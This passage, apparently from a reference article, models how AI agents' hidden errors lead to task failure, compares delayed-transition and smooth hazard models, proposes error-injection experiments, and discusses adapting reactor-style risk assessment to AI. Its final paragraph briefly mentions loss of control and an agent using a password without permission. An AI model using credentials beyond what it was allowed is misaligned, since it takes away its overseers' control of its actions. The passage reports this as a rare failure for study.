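| 0.25 | 0.64 |

At a recovery rate of 0.25, five out of six contaminated runs recover before they fail, and the marginal hazard settles at about 0.005. Halving the error rate without recovery gives a survival probability of only 0.31, the same as a recovery rate of 0.05 gives.

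The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied cannot show an agent's recovery rate, because the sample leaves out runs that recovered and succeeded. Experiments that place agents in a known bad state are more useful. CUA-Recovery, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, starts agents from 2,250 desktop states that already contain an error, and the best agents noticed the error 44 per cent of the time. In another experiment, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91 per cent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent. The recovery rate therefore probably depends on the type of error.

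### Do hidden errors behave like delayed transitions?

The three-state chain is close to the stimulus-driven theory, in which a condition activates an event that then happens after a delay. Here the activation is a false belief or a bad plan, and the delay is the time until it does harm, unless the agent recovers first. This suggests that activation followed by a delay describes early hidden errors better than a hazard that rises smoothly with the number of steps, though this is the reference's own conjecture and not a published result.

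Success rates alone cannot settle the matter. A hazard that follows the last column of the first table, and depends on nothing but the step number, produces exactly the same survival curve as the chain. The two models differ in what they predict for particular runs. For runs still going after 50 steps, the chances of failing within the next ten steps are:

| Condition after 50 steps | Activation and delay | Smooth rate |
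|---|---|---|
| No hidden error | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Hidden error | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The evidence so far slightly favours the delayed version. In Serval's ledger experiment, a wrong count stayed wrong until something corrected it, as a lasting hidden error should. The split state in PrefixGuard's automaton is another case where a recorded lapse separated runs with otherwise similar histories, although those runs also differed in uncontrolled ways.

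In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, errors typically began early, and the median distance from error to symptom was 5.5 steps. The median was 5 steps for invented facts, 6 for wrong decisions and 8.5 for misread observations, which fits the idea that each type of stimulus has its own delay. The mean distance was 17.9 steps and the longest was 126. A constant failure rate with the same median would give a mean of about 8. Part of the difference arises because the sample mixes two kinds of system, one with much longer runs. If each kind has its own constant rate, the expected mean is about 14.

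However, those distances end where the agent gave its final answer or the run stopped, so in many runs they may measure only how much of the run was left. In such runs the harm comes from a check at the end, and a constant failure rate of 0.05 per step before it is the wrong model. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single test after the last one. With an error rate of 0.03 per step and no recovery, the hazard is zero until the test, and 22 per cent of runs pass. If errors clear at a rate of 0.25 per step, 89 per cent pass. Unlike a smooth rate, the theory of delayed transitions can represent a check at a fixed time.

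A sceptic can object that if the analyst chooses both when the hidden error entered and how long it lay dormant, the model can fit almost any record of failures. Annotators who already know that a run failed will tend to find an early cause for it. AI judges are also unreliable at finding the first mistake. Wang and colleagues report that, on a large set of runs annotated by people, the best of six AI judges found it in fewer than a third of cases.

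The best reply is to create activations rather than search for them. An experimenter can insert a false statement at a chosen step in a random half of the runs, leave the other half clean, and record when each run fails. Wang and colleagues describe designs of this type, including one that varies the number of steps between learning a fact and needing it. With the rates in the three-state chain, 30 runs in each group would be enough to see the difference. About 12 of the runs with the inserted error would fail within ten steps, compared with about 2 of the clean runs. With a smooth rate, about 7 would fail in each group.

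An immediate rise in new errors would suggest self-conditioning, the effect that Sinha and colleagues found, while a rise only after several steps would suggest a delay. However, an error that an experimenter inserts may be easier or harder to notice than one the agent makes itself.

### Carrying probabilistic risk assessment over to AI

Reactor analysts use these equations within probabilistic risk assessment, which is itself difficult to apply to AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 22 experts and their own analysis to point out that the classical methods assume analysts can identify and specify in advance how a system fails. Language models work in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide the error, and make decisions by opaque logic. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider the classical methods a poor fit "without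 significant adaptation".

One adaptation they describe traces how a system's characteristics could lead to harm. It states its assumptions and gives bands of risk instead of exact probabilities calculated from failure records. Another uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which events make others more likely. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so, like fault trees, they have trouble representing a pump failure that heats the water for the other pumps.

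Jackson and colleagues also criticise most current AI risk models for being static. These models describe one likely sequence of events, while attackers and defenders adapt to each other during an attack and from month to month. Adding time and feedback is technically possible, but it means estimating more quantities. Ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, and most models assume the parameters are independent. The alternative is to keep the models static and replace them often, though participants doubted that the field has the resources to do this.

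Validation is the most serious gap. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as testing how strongly the result depends on each uncertain input, but concede that these do not show a model is right. They also expect analysts to need several models for different purposes. Even if these models give different estimates of a risk, the same countermeasure may reduce it most in all of them.

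Their subject is catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, a much larger problem than whether one agent finishes one task. Ordinary failures of single runs are common, and experimenters can repeat the runs in a test environment, so a hazard model for these failures can meet the test that the larger models cannot. The same experiments may produce few or no cases of rare and serious failures, such as an agent using a password without permission.
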